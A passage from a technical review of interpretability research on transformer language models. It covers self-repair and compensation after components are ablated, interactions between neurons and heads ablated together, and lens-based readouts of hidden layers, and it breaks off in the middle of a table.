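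Most of the compensation came from two responses. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks' share grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the response.

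McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, although it could still contribute in GPT-2 small. They conjectured that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that still work without them.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of the repair in the two-name task. They found that one of the negative name movers plays the same role across all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which helps the model predict "war". When the name movers are ablated, the head has less to suppress, so the score recovers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads.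 The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact model, and they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families while the models read ordinary text, and defined

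self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect,

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete.

Some of it happened without any later head or neuron changing its output. Just before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes,

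change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation could make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treated this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100% to get a usable average.

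A small number of neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda called this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

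The amount of repair also varied. For the same head, later layers might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated unit already respond to that unit in the intact model, usually by counteracting it. Ablation removes the signal they were counteracting, so their counteracting effect disappears too.

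A single ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. In the last row of the table above, B = 2 − A rises steadily as A weakens. A different B might stay at 0 until A fell below 0.5 and then jump to 2. Ablating A gives B = 2 in both cases, but setting A to 1 gives B = 1 in the first and B = 0 in the second. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied how strongly they disturbed a unit.

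Their task was to judge whether a factual statement is true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each of four models, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%.

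The dose λ describes how much of the core's original signal is left:

core activation = midpoint + λ × (original − partner) / 2,

where the midpoint lies halfway between the activations on the two statements. If a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, λ = 1 leaves it at 6, λ = 0 sets it to 4, and λ = −1 sets it to 2.

The experimenters then used a nested counterfactual intervention. They set the core to a chosen dose, then replaced a later component's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement when the core receives the same dose relative to that statement. The resulting fall in the score is the later component's contribution, E(λ), which is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The core's dose stays the same during the replacement, so its own direct effect cancels out.

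Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, most contributions came close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive. For example, the fitted line for one neuron in the Qwen model gives −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout, but less strongly at each step, so it would appear to compensate if someone looked only at the change.

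The experiments covered instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, most of them MLP neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may not hold more widely, because the experimenters selected components that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. At two intermediate doses not used for fitting, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted the responses at these doses considerably better, so the response is gradual but not exactly linear.

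The same method also worked on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The core was two of the three name movers, and the intervention could reach ten later heads from the original circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of these were backup name movers, but the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next.

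### Which earlier findings still stand

The new account does not change the earlier measurements. Ablating the name movers still lowers the score by only 5%, and later layers in the Chinchilla model still make up about 70% of the loss. The counterweights also fit well with the MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues saw lowering the top answer and with the anti-erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda described. The new result extends those cases to more components and describes them all in the same form.

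The estimate for layer normalisation also stands, although normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They replaced one signal with another instead of deleting it, so the residual stream was less likely to shrink.

The account undermines the inference that a component must have been idle because it contributes more after an ablation. It could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, since an ordinary ablation delivers a different dose on each input. If mean ablation sets the core neuron in the example to 4.5, the dose is 0.25. For another pair of statements, with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same replacement value gives a dose of 2.5. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

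For the backup heads, the change is smaller than the word "counterweight" suggests. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the core weakens, but its contribution in the intact model is own + γ, which can be zero or positive. For example, the backup unit B = 2 − A has a negative slope but contributes nothing before the ablation. The negative slopes are therefore compatible with McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads have no large negative effect in the intact model. The experiment is good evidence that these heads respond gradually instead of switching on, but it does not show that each one opposed the right name beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that other components might activate only under ablation.

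A newer study divides the repair into its sources. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that copy the right name in several models and wrote the drop at the output as

D(S) = direct effect of S − released suppression − backup response − normalisation.

Released suppression is the part of the repair that comes from the copy-suppression heads, and the backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, led to a repair of 0.97 logits, of which released suppression supplied 0.32 and the backup response 0.51. The backup response may also include components that already opposed the ablated heads before the ablation, so these figures don't show how much of the repair came from a reduction in such opposition.

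In a more informative experiment on the Pythia models, they removed the copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads and left it in place everywhere else. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads therefore do not simply react to the loss of that output from their own input. They could still depend on it through other components, and the slopes measured by Ahmad and colleagues would include this indirect dependence.

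Gupta and colleagues also found that repair weakens as models grow. They compared models at the point where the ablated heads had a direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, later components more than made up for the loss, and the score rose by about 0.05. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score fell by about 0.38, so ablating heads with the same direct effect can change the score by very different amounts.

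### How compensation changes a measured interaction

A drop at the output combines what a unit contributed with how later layers responded to its absence. Writing r(S) for the self-repair that follows the ablation of a set S, D(S) is the direct effect of S minus r(S). If two neurons in the same layer have direct effects that simply add up, those effects cancel in the formula for the interaction, which leaves

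Δ(i,j) = r(i,j) − r(i) − r(j).

Later layers then produce the whole interaction. It is positive if their repair of the joint ablation is larger than the sum of their repairs of the single ablations, and negative if it is smaller. In the table, each neuron has a direct effect of 1.

| Response of later layers | D(i) | D(j) | D(i,j) | Δ(i,j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Restore half of any loss | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
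| Restore any loss, up to a limit of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Restore 1, but only if both neurons are missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The drops in the third row match those of an OR gate, and the drops in the fourth row match those of an AND gate, even though the neurons do the same thing in every row. An experimenter who sees only the output cannot tell whether the gate is in the neurons or in later layers.

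In the second row, a response proportional to the loss shrinks the drops but creates no interaction. If all compensation were exactly linear, first-order ablation would underestimate neurons' contributions, but the sign of Δ would still be correct. The evidence does not support assuming that all compensation is linear. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both at a low dose changed later components more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each one alone. They attribute the excess to the fact that, in the single tests, the undisturbed core neuron still carries part of the signal. In the formula above, extra repair of this kind would make Δ more positive and could look like synergy.

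### Whether the response belongs to the unit

The discussion so far treats the later response as a distortion of a unit's true contribution. The opposing view is that the response is part of what the unit does in this network, so removing it from the measurement changes the question. Rushing and Nanda themselves note that if later layers fully repair the loss of a head with a large direct effect, it is unclear whether the head is irrelevant or important but compensated for.

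The total effect is the better measure of A's value when B always opposes A. If B = −A/2, B cancels half of A's contribution every time the network runs. The network therefore gains only 1 from A, as D(A) indicates, and the direct effect of 2 overstates A's value. If B is instead a backup unit, with B = 2 − A, A supplies the entire score in the intact network, yet D(A) is 0. The total effect correctly predicts the score without A, but it doesn't show which unit produced the score before the ablation.

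Measuring only the direct effect misses more, because many units act only through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the two-name circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name matter because they change where the name movers attend, so a measurement that held the name movers fixed would miss this effect.

Holding later components fixed can also lower the score further. Gupta and colleagues ablated copying heads with a direct effect of 0.89 logits in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the score fell by 0.48. When they also held the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the score fell by 1.77, about twice the direct effect. Blocking the repair did not isolate the ablated heads' contribution, because the components left free still responded to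 the unusual combination of missing and frozen heads.

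## Ablating components together in known circuits

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which make 10,296 pairs of heads and 66 pairs of blocks. With so few components, researchers can ablate pairs and groups directly, especially in circuits whose parts they already know. These experiments have found both positive and negative interactions, although the ablated components are much larger than neurons.

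### The interaction inside a single ablation

The effect of ablating even one component includes an interaction, because it depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyze this for activation patching, which compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks information needed for the right answer. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its clean activation.

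Treat the component M as one unit, and everything that reaches later layers without passing through M as another unit, the rest. Each can be clean or corrupted, which makes four runs:

Δ(M, rest) = both clean − only M clean − only the rest clean + both corrupted.

Noising compares the run where both are clean with the run where only the rest is clean. Denoising compares the run where only M is clean with the run where both are corrupted. It follows that

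drop from noising = gain from denoising + Δ(M, rest).

Researchers usually report the drop from noising as the importance of M, so their scores include the interaction without showing it separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the size of the interaction in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences from the two-name task. The corrupted sentences used different names and repeated none of them. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the score is the same logit difference as before.

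| Head | Role | Drop from noising | Gain from denoising | Δ with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the score more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the score only slightly because the rest of the model compensates. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Its signal is useless unless other heads also have their clean activations, so it ranks 2nd of 144 by noising and 19th by denoising. Denoising can therefore hide interactions too, since it measures a component's contribution only when everything else is corrupted, just as noising measures it only when everything else is clean.

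The interaction also depends on how much the two prompts differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

Δ(M, rest) = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_rest,

where δ_M and δ_rest are the changes in the outputs of M and the rest between the two prompts, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. If all later steps are linear, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically for subject-verb agreement (rank correlation 0.996), where the prompts differ by one word. For the two-name task the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, and 0.509 when it used different ones.

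### The Greater-Than circuit

A component's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which other components it interacts with, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated pairs. One of the circuits they studied compares years in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The score is the mean logit of endings above 32 minus that of endings up to 32. To ablate an MLP block, they replaced its output with its average output over prompts in which the first year ends in 01.

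Ablating MLP1, the block in layer 1 (counting from 0), lowered the score by 0.374. Ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 24% more than the sum of the single drops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a cross-interaction of +0.216 for this pair. This equals −Δ, so

Δ(MLP1, MLP2) = 0.374 + 0.517 − 1.107 = −0.216,

and the blocks are functionally redundant. Once MLP1 is gone, MLP2 is worth 0.733 instead of 0.517. The table gives all six pairs of early blocks after the same conversion. In the last column, each block received its activation from the matching year-01 prompt instead of the average.

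| Pair | Δ, mean ablation | Δ, matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0, MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0, MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0, MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1, MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP1, MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP2, MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues, who first traced this circuit, described the early blocks as a chain in which each block relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. The positive values fit that description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude from the two negative values that MLP2 overlaps in function with both MLP1 and MLP3. Because the score is measured at the output, the overlap could lie in the blocks themselves or in how later layers compensate for their ablation.

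### Chains and gates

A chain, in which one unit feeds the next, gives a positive Δ just as an AND gate does. The four runs that define Δ give the same results for both, but a fifth run can distinguish them by ablating A while holding B at its activation from the intact model.

| Mechanism | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Δ(A,B) | Without A, B held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
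| Gate: a later step computes A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Chain: B copies A, and the score is B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

In the chain, holding B fixed restores the score because B was A's only route to the output. In the gate, B never changed, so holding it fixed makes no difference. Real components often act through several routes, so holding one fixed would restore only part of the score.

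This ambiguity affects any pair of units in different layers. In the two-name circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name with each of the nine earlier heads that help detect it. All 36 pairs had a positive Δ, from 0.004 to 0.503. Heimersheim and Nanda would call these AND structures, but the steering heads use information from the detecting heads, so a chain is enough to explain this.

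Chains can also have a negative Δ if the later unit harms the score. The same steering heads influence two heads that lower the right name's logit, and all eight of these pairs had a negative Δ, from −0.112 to −0.630. For example, L10H7 lowers the score by 1.25 in the intact model but only by 0.62 without the steering head L8H6. Removing L8H6 therefore removes its help but also reduces the harm from L10H7. The sign of Δ classifies the two heads as redundant, although neither could perform the other's function.

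*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the interaction between edits to two layers exactly equals a double integral of a mixed second derivative of the score. Khemais explains this interaction by how the first edit changes the second component's input and therefore its output. That describes the chain in the table but not the gate, where B's output is the same with or without A and the interaction arises later. The paper also tests components of a two-name circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small, and reports a measurable interaction for three of five pairs of names. For Sarah and Tom, the joint drop was 0.117 smaller than the sum of the single drops, so Δ was +0.117. Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign from the single drops and doubts that a simple one exists.

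Two neurons in the same MLP layer can't form a chain, so comparing them rules out the most common alternative to a gate. However, later repair or normalisation can still produce a positive Δ even without a gate.

Some positive interactions look like neither a chain nor a gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the two-name circuit, using activations from the corrupted sentences, and the score fell by about 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so Δ between the circuit and the other heads was about +2.5. The other heads raised the score while the circuit was intact, but shifted it towards the wrong name by 1.08 once the circuit was ablated. This may be because ablating only the circuit leaves some heads carrying information from one sentence and the rest from another, whereas ablating every head makes them consistent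 again.

### Finding backups after the main heads are gone

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives an algorithm for finding backup components. The experimenter supplies a set S of main components, and the algorithm scores every other component u as follows.

1. Ablate u alone and record how every logit changes from the intact model.
2. Ablate all of S together, and record the logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate u as well, and record how every logit changes from that baseline.
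4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The size of a change is

E = Σ p(x) [c(x) − c̄]²,

where p(x) is the intact model's probability for token x, c(x) is the change in that token's logit, and c̄ is the average change weighted by p. Subtracting c̄ ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, since softmax would cancel it. The experimenters average E over prompts. An idle backup has little effect in step 1 and a large one in step 3, so it gets a high score, while an irrelevant component has little effect in either step.

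For an ordinary score such as a logit difference, ablating S first increases the drop from removing u by D(S and u) − D(S) − D(u), which is −Δ(u,S) if S counts as one unit. This number includes both the pairwise and the higher-order interactions between u and the members of S. It therefore detects a three-input OR gate, which pairwise tests miss. If S contains two of the inputs, ablating the third lowers the output by 1 once S is gone. With three main heads and 141 candidates, the method needs 283 runs beyond the intact one, whereas testing every candidate with every main head separately would take 567 and still miss the triple interactions.

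However, E measures the size of an effect but not its direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L11H2, one of the eight documented backup heads in the two-name circuit, lowers the score by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the three name movers are ablated. Its Δ with the name movers is therefore −0.60, but the size of its effect shrinks. A method based on growth in effect size could rank such a head too low.

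On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, with the name movers as S, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, though only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. When heads were ranked by single ablation, backups outranked other heads 60% of the time. The experimenters also used 16 other sets of three heads as S, each matching the name movers in depth and in how much its removal disturbed the model. Backups then outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

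The experimenters also compared joint drops with sums of single drops, this time replacing head outputs with zero. The intact score was 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Sum minus joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | −0.63 |

Removing all eleven heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Treating each group as one unit gives Δ(name movers, backups) = 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. The damage from ablating the name movers rises from 0.28 with the backups intact to 1.00 with the backups ablated. Nearly all the redundancy is therefore between the groups. An experimenter who tested only the name movers would have found their effects almost perfectly additive.

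It is less clear which backups are responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each one's interaction with the three name movers, ablating heads with activations from corrupted sentences instead of zeros. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had interactions of magnitude 0.02 or less. The eight values of Δ sum to about −1.06, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of that. Much of what looks like substitution in this circuit may therefore come from a head that favours the wrong name until the name movers are ablated.

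The method's broader results are weaker. Across four kinds of main heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with how much each component repaired in separate tests. In eight other language models, which have no documented backups, removing the main heads along with ten heads the method chose did more damage than removing them along with ten random heads. In three of the eight, removing the next most obvious heads instead did even more damage.

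Ablating a larger group of heads can reduce performance even more than ablating its best-known members alone. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to sort its attention heads into communities whose outputs and inputs align. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads, which let the model copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt. Ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the model's advantage on repeated random text, and ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7%. Ablating random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%.

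Wang infers that the other 25 heads carry redundant machinery, but that depends on the effect of ablating those 25 together while leaving the five intact. If this ablation removes x%, then Δ between the two groups is 60.8 + x − 94.7 = x − 33.9 percentage points. The groups are redundant if x is below 33.9 and synergistic if it is above. x could be high even if ablating any one of the 25 heads has little effect, since some of them may supply information that the induction heads need.

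### Feature triplets in a single-cell model

Few studies have ablated three units in every combination. Kendiukhov (2026) did so in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, using Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The units were features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Kendiukhov built eight triplets, each with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triplets, the features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. He ablated every combination in 200 cells and measured the effect on features in layer 17.

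The main result is a ratio,

R = |d(A,B,C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

where d is Cohen's d, the average change in a layer-17 feature divided by a measure of spread. R was 0.59 for triplets from the same process, while the matching ratio for pairs was 0.74 in an earlier experiment. Of 5,000 effects on individual layer-17 features, 4,703 were subadditive (R below 1), 290 were additive and 7 were superadditive. Kendiukhov calls subadditive effects redundant and superadditive ones synergistic. He concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated, and that the model has no logic gates that require several features of a process at once.

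An AND gate produces subadditive damage, so the numbers don't support the conclusion about gates. The table applies the same ratio to simple mechanisms, using ordinary drops instead of d.

| Mechanism | Each single drop | Ratio for two | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input AND gate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Chain of three features | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Each feature adds 3, but the target can only fall from 5 to 0 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
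| Three-input OR gate | 0 | Undefined | Infinite |

In each of the first three rows, the ratio is lower for three features than for two. Only the OR gate, where the features can replace each other, is superadditive. So in the terms used here, the seven superadditive cases are the ones in which redundancy outweighs synergy.

Kendiukhov also reports that ablating a third feature changed little once the other two were gone, and infers that two features already capture most of the information. That would follow if the experiment had added features one at a time, but it removed them. If the third feature carried a redundant copy of the information, losing it should matter more after the other copies were gone. An AND gate or a chain would produce the small effect reported for the third ablation.

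The results don't establish that Geneformer contains AND gates either. Each triplet spans three layers, so a feature in layer 0 may act through the related features in layers 5 and 11. The autoencoder at layer 17 also keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the others to zero, so once an ablation has switched off a layer-17 feature, further ablations can't lower it.

The definition of R causes further problems. It uses absolute values, so if one feature raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 1, ablating both gives a ratio of 0 even though the effects add up. The paper also doesn't specify which spread d divides by. Suppose it is the spread of the changes across cells, and that the three features have equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating two of them doubles the average change but multiplies the spread by only √2, so the ratio is 1/√2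 = 0.71. For three it is 1/√3 = 0.58. Both are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the features in this example don't interact. If d instead divides by the spread of the activations themselves, small additive effects would give ratios near 1, and the reported values would need another explanation.

Interactions between pairs are more than enough to account for the lower ratio for triplets, so it doesn't show that redundancy deepens either. If three features each have an effect of 1 and every pair has a ratio of 0.74, each pairwise Δ is 2 − 1.48 = +0.52. With no triple interaction, the joint effect would be 3 − 1.56 = 1.44 and the ratio would be 0.48. The reported ratio is higher, at 0.59.

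Kendiukhov's paper also defines the triple interaction, with the same formula and sign as Δ(i,j,k), but classifies effects by R instead. Measuring signed changes in activation would avoid the problems with absolute values and spread, and choosing all three features from one layer would rule out chains. A floor in the target's activation could still look like a gate, so the experiment would also need targets that stay well above zero after any one feature is ablated.

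## Reading a prediction out of a hidden layer

If an experimenter reads the score at a hidden layer, later layers cannot compensate for an ablation or add interactions of their own. But a hidden layer's activations normally pass through the remaining layers to become a prediction, so the experimenter has to replace those layers with something simpler. The table lists five common replacements. In the formulas, h is the residual stream vector at the chosen layer, W is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the normalisation the model applies just before W.

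| Readout | Score | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w·h + b, with w and b trained on labels | Ignored |
| Logit lens | W norm(h) | Ignored |
| Tuned lens | W norm(Ah + b), with A and b trained to match the final output | Imitated |
| Jacobian lens | W norm(Jh), where J is an average of the later layers' slopes | Averaged over |
| Direct logit attribution | W o / S, where o is one component's output and S the final scale | Ignored, apart from S |

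### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on one layer's activations while the network stays frozen. For each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts the probe's weights to predict labels that the experimenter supplies. A probe requires only that a weighted sum can separate the labels, so it can work at an early layer whose activations look nothing like the network's output.

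The same freedom makes a probe's score hard to interpret. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance. If a probe depends on a neuron that later layers ignore, ablating that neuron ruins the probe's score without changing the network's output.

### The logit lens

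The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden layer's stream vector, as if the network ended there. It requires no additional training.

The final stream vector is the hidden one plus the outputs of all later layers, so Belrose and colleagues describe the lens as zero-ablating those layers, or setting their outputs to zero. A common problem with zero ablation is that if the later layers add a vector far from zero on average, the unembedding gets an input unlike any in training.

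The lens also assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing at every depth. The architecture does not guarantee this, but nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect it. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. In GPT-2, the lens often showed a rough guess that later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The very earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense.

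Other models fit the assumption less well. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction over a large body of text differed from the model's real average prediction by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. Subtracting one run from another to get a drop would cancel a constant error in the logits, but not an error caused by directions that change their meaning between layers.

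Researchers now often apply the lens only to later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how language models choose a script to write in, uses only the last ten because early readouts can be poorly calibrated. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek V3, a much larger model than GPT-2, the lens recovered two hidden numbers and their sum at positions where the text held only filler tokens. It did so in layers 30 to 60, roughly the upper half of the model. However, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that a high score shows that a value lines up with the model's output format but does not show whether later layers use it.

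### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding but adds a learned correction at each layer. It multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b before the final normalisation. They trained A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, so the lens approximates the later layers as far as a linear map plus a constant can.

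Reusing the unembedding keeps the correction small. For GPT-2 small, a full probe over the vocabulary would need 50,257 × 768 weights per layer (about 39 million), while A has 768 × 768 (about 590,000). Training A to match the model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens also means that A can't lower its loss by learning patterns in text that those predictions don't reflect.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer language model on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens's top guess was the correct next token.

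| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses do badly at early layers, partly because the model has not yet computed the answer. The tuned lens's advantage at these layers may depend little on the input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, A had almost no effect, and b accounted for nearly all of the difference from the logit lens. Since b is the same for every input, the tuned lens mainly offered a better default guess. It would therefore add little to a measurement of what ablating a neuron in those layers does, because b doesn't change when the neuron does.

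At middle layers, the tuned lens can predict the model's final answer before the model has computed it. On one prompt, Claude had to identify Mars before it could give the answer "red". The lens showed "red" 38% of the way through the model, while Claude was still working out that the planet was Mars. Training rewards the lens for any clue to the final answer, including clues that later layers don't use.

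Suppose neurons A and C always have the same value, and later layers read only A. A lens that takes half its signal from each will match the model on every natural input. If an experimenter then ablates C, the lens's score falls by half, although the model's output stays the same. Belrose and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch by finding the directions that most affected the lens and ablating them in the model. Those directions tended to affect the model's output too, but the lens could still be wrong about a particular neuron.

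### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to measure what an activation causes instead of what it predicts. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final stream vector changes when an experimenter slightly changes each coordinate at layer ℓ. The slopes vary from text to text because the later layers are nonlinear, so the lens uses their average,

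J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)],

taken over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the usual normalisation and unembedding gives a score for every word. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged.

In the duplicate-neuron example, changing C has no effect on later layers, so the Jacobian lens gives C no credit. Including later positions also matters, because a model may store a fact at one token and use it several tokens later.

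Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step, such as "Mars", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these intermediates best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and substantial on four, and the tuned lens came last. They also removed the direction that each lens assigned to an intermediate. On questions that take several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

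None of the lenses worked at early layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readouts were mostly noise. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, it began to show intermediates that the logit lens largely missed, and from about 62% the two lenses increasingly agreed. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the early readouts may be noisy because the lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words.

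Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, replicated its core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions, because versions limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. The lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so it is a questionable choice when the score is the model's next-token logit.

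Averaging creates another problem for measuring synergy. Suppose a later layer multiplies neurons a and b, and in typical text each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The product's slope with respect to a is b, and its slope with respect to b is a. Both slopes average ½, so the lens outputs a/2 + b/2 instead of ab.

| | Both on | Without a | Without b | Without both | Δ(a,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
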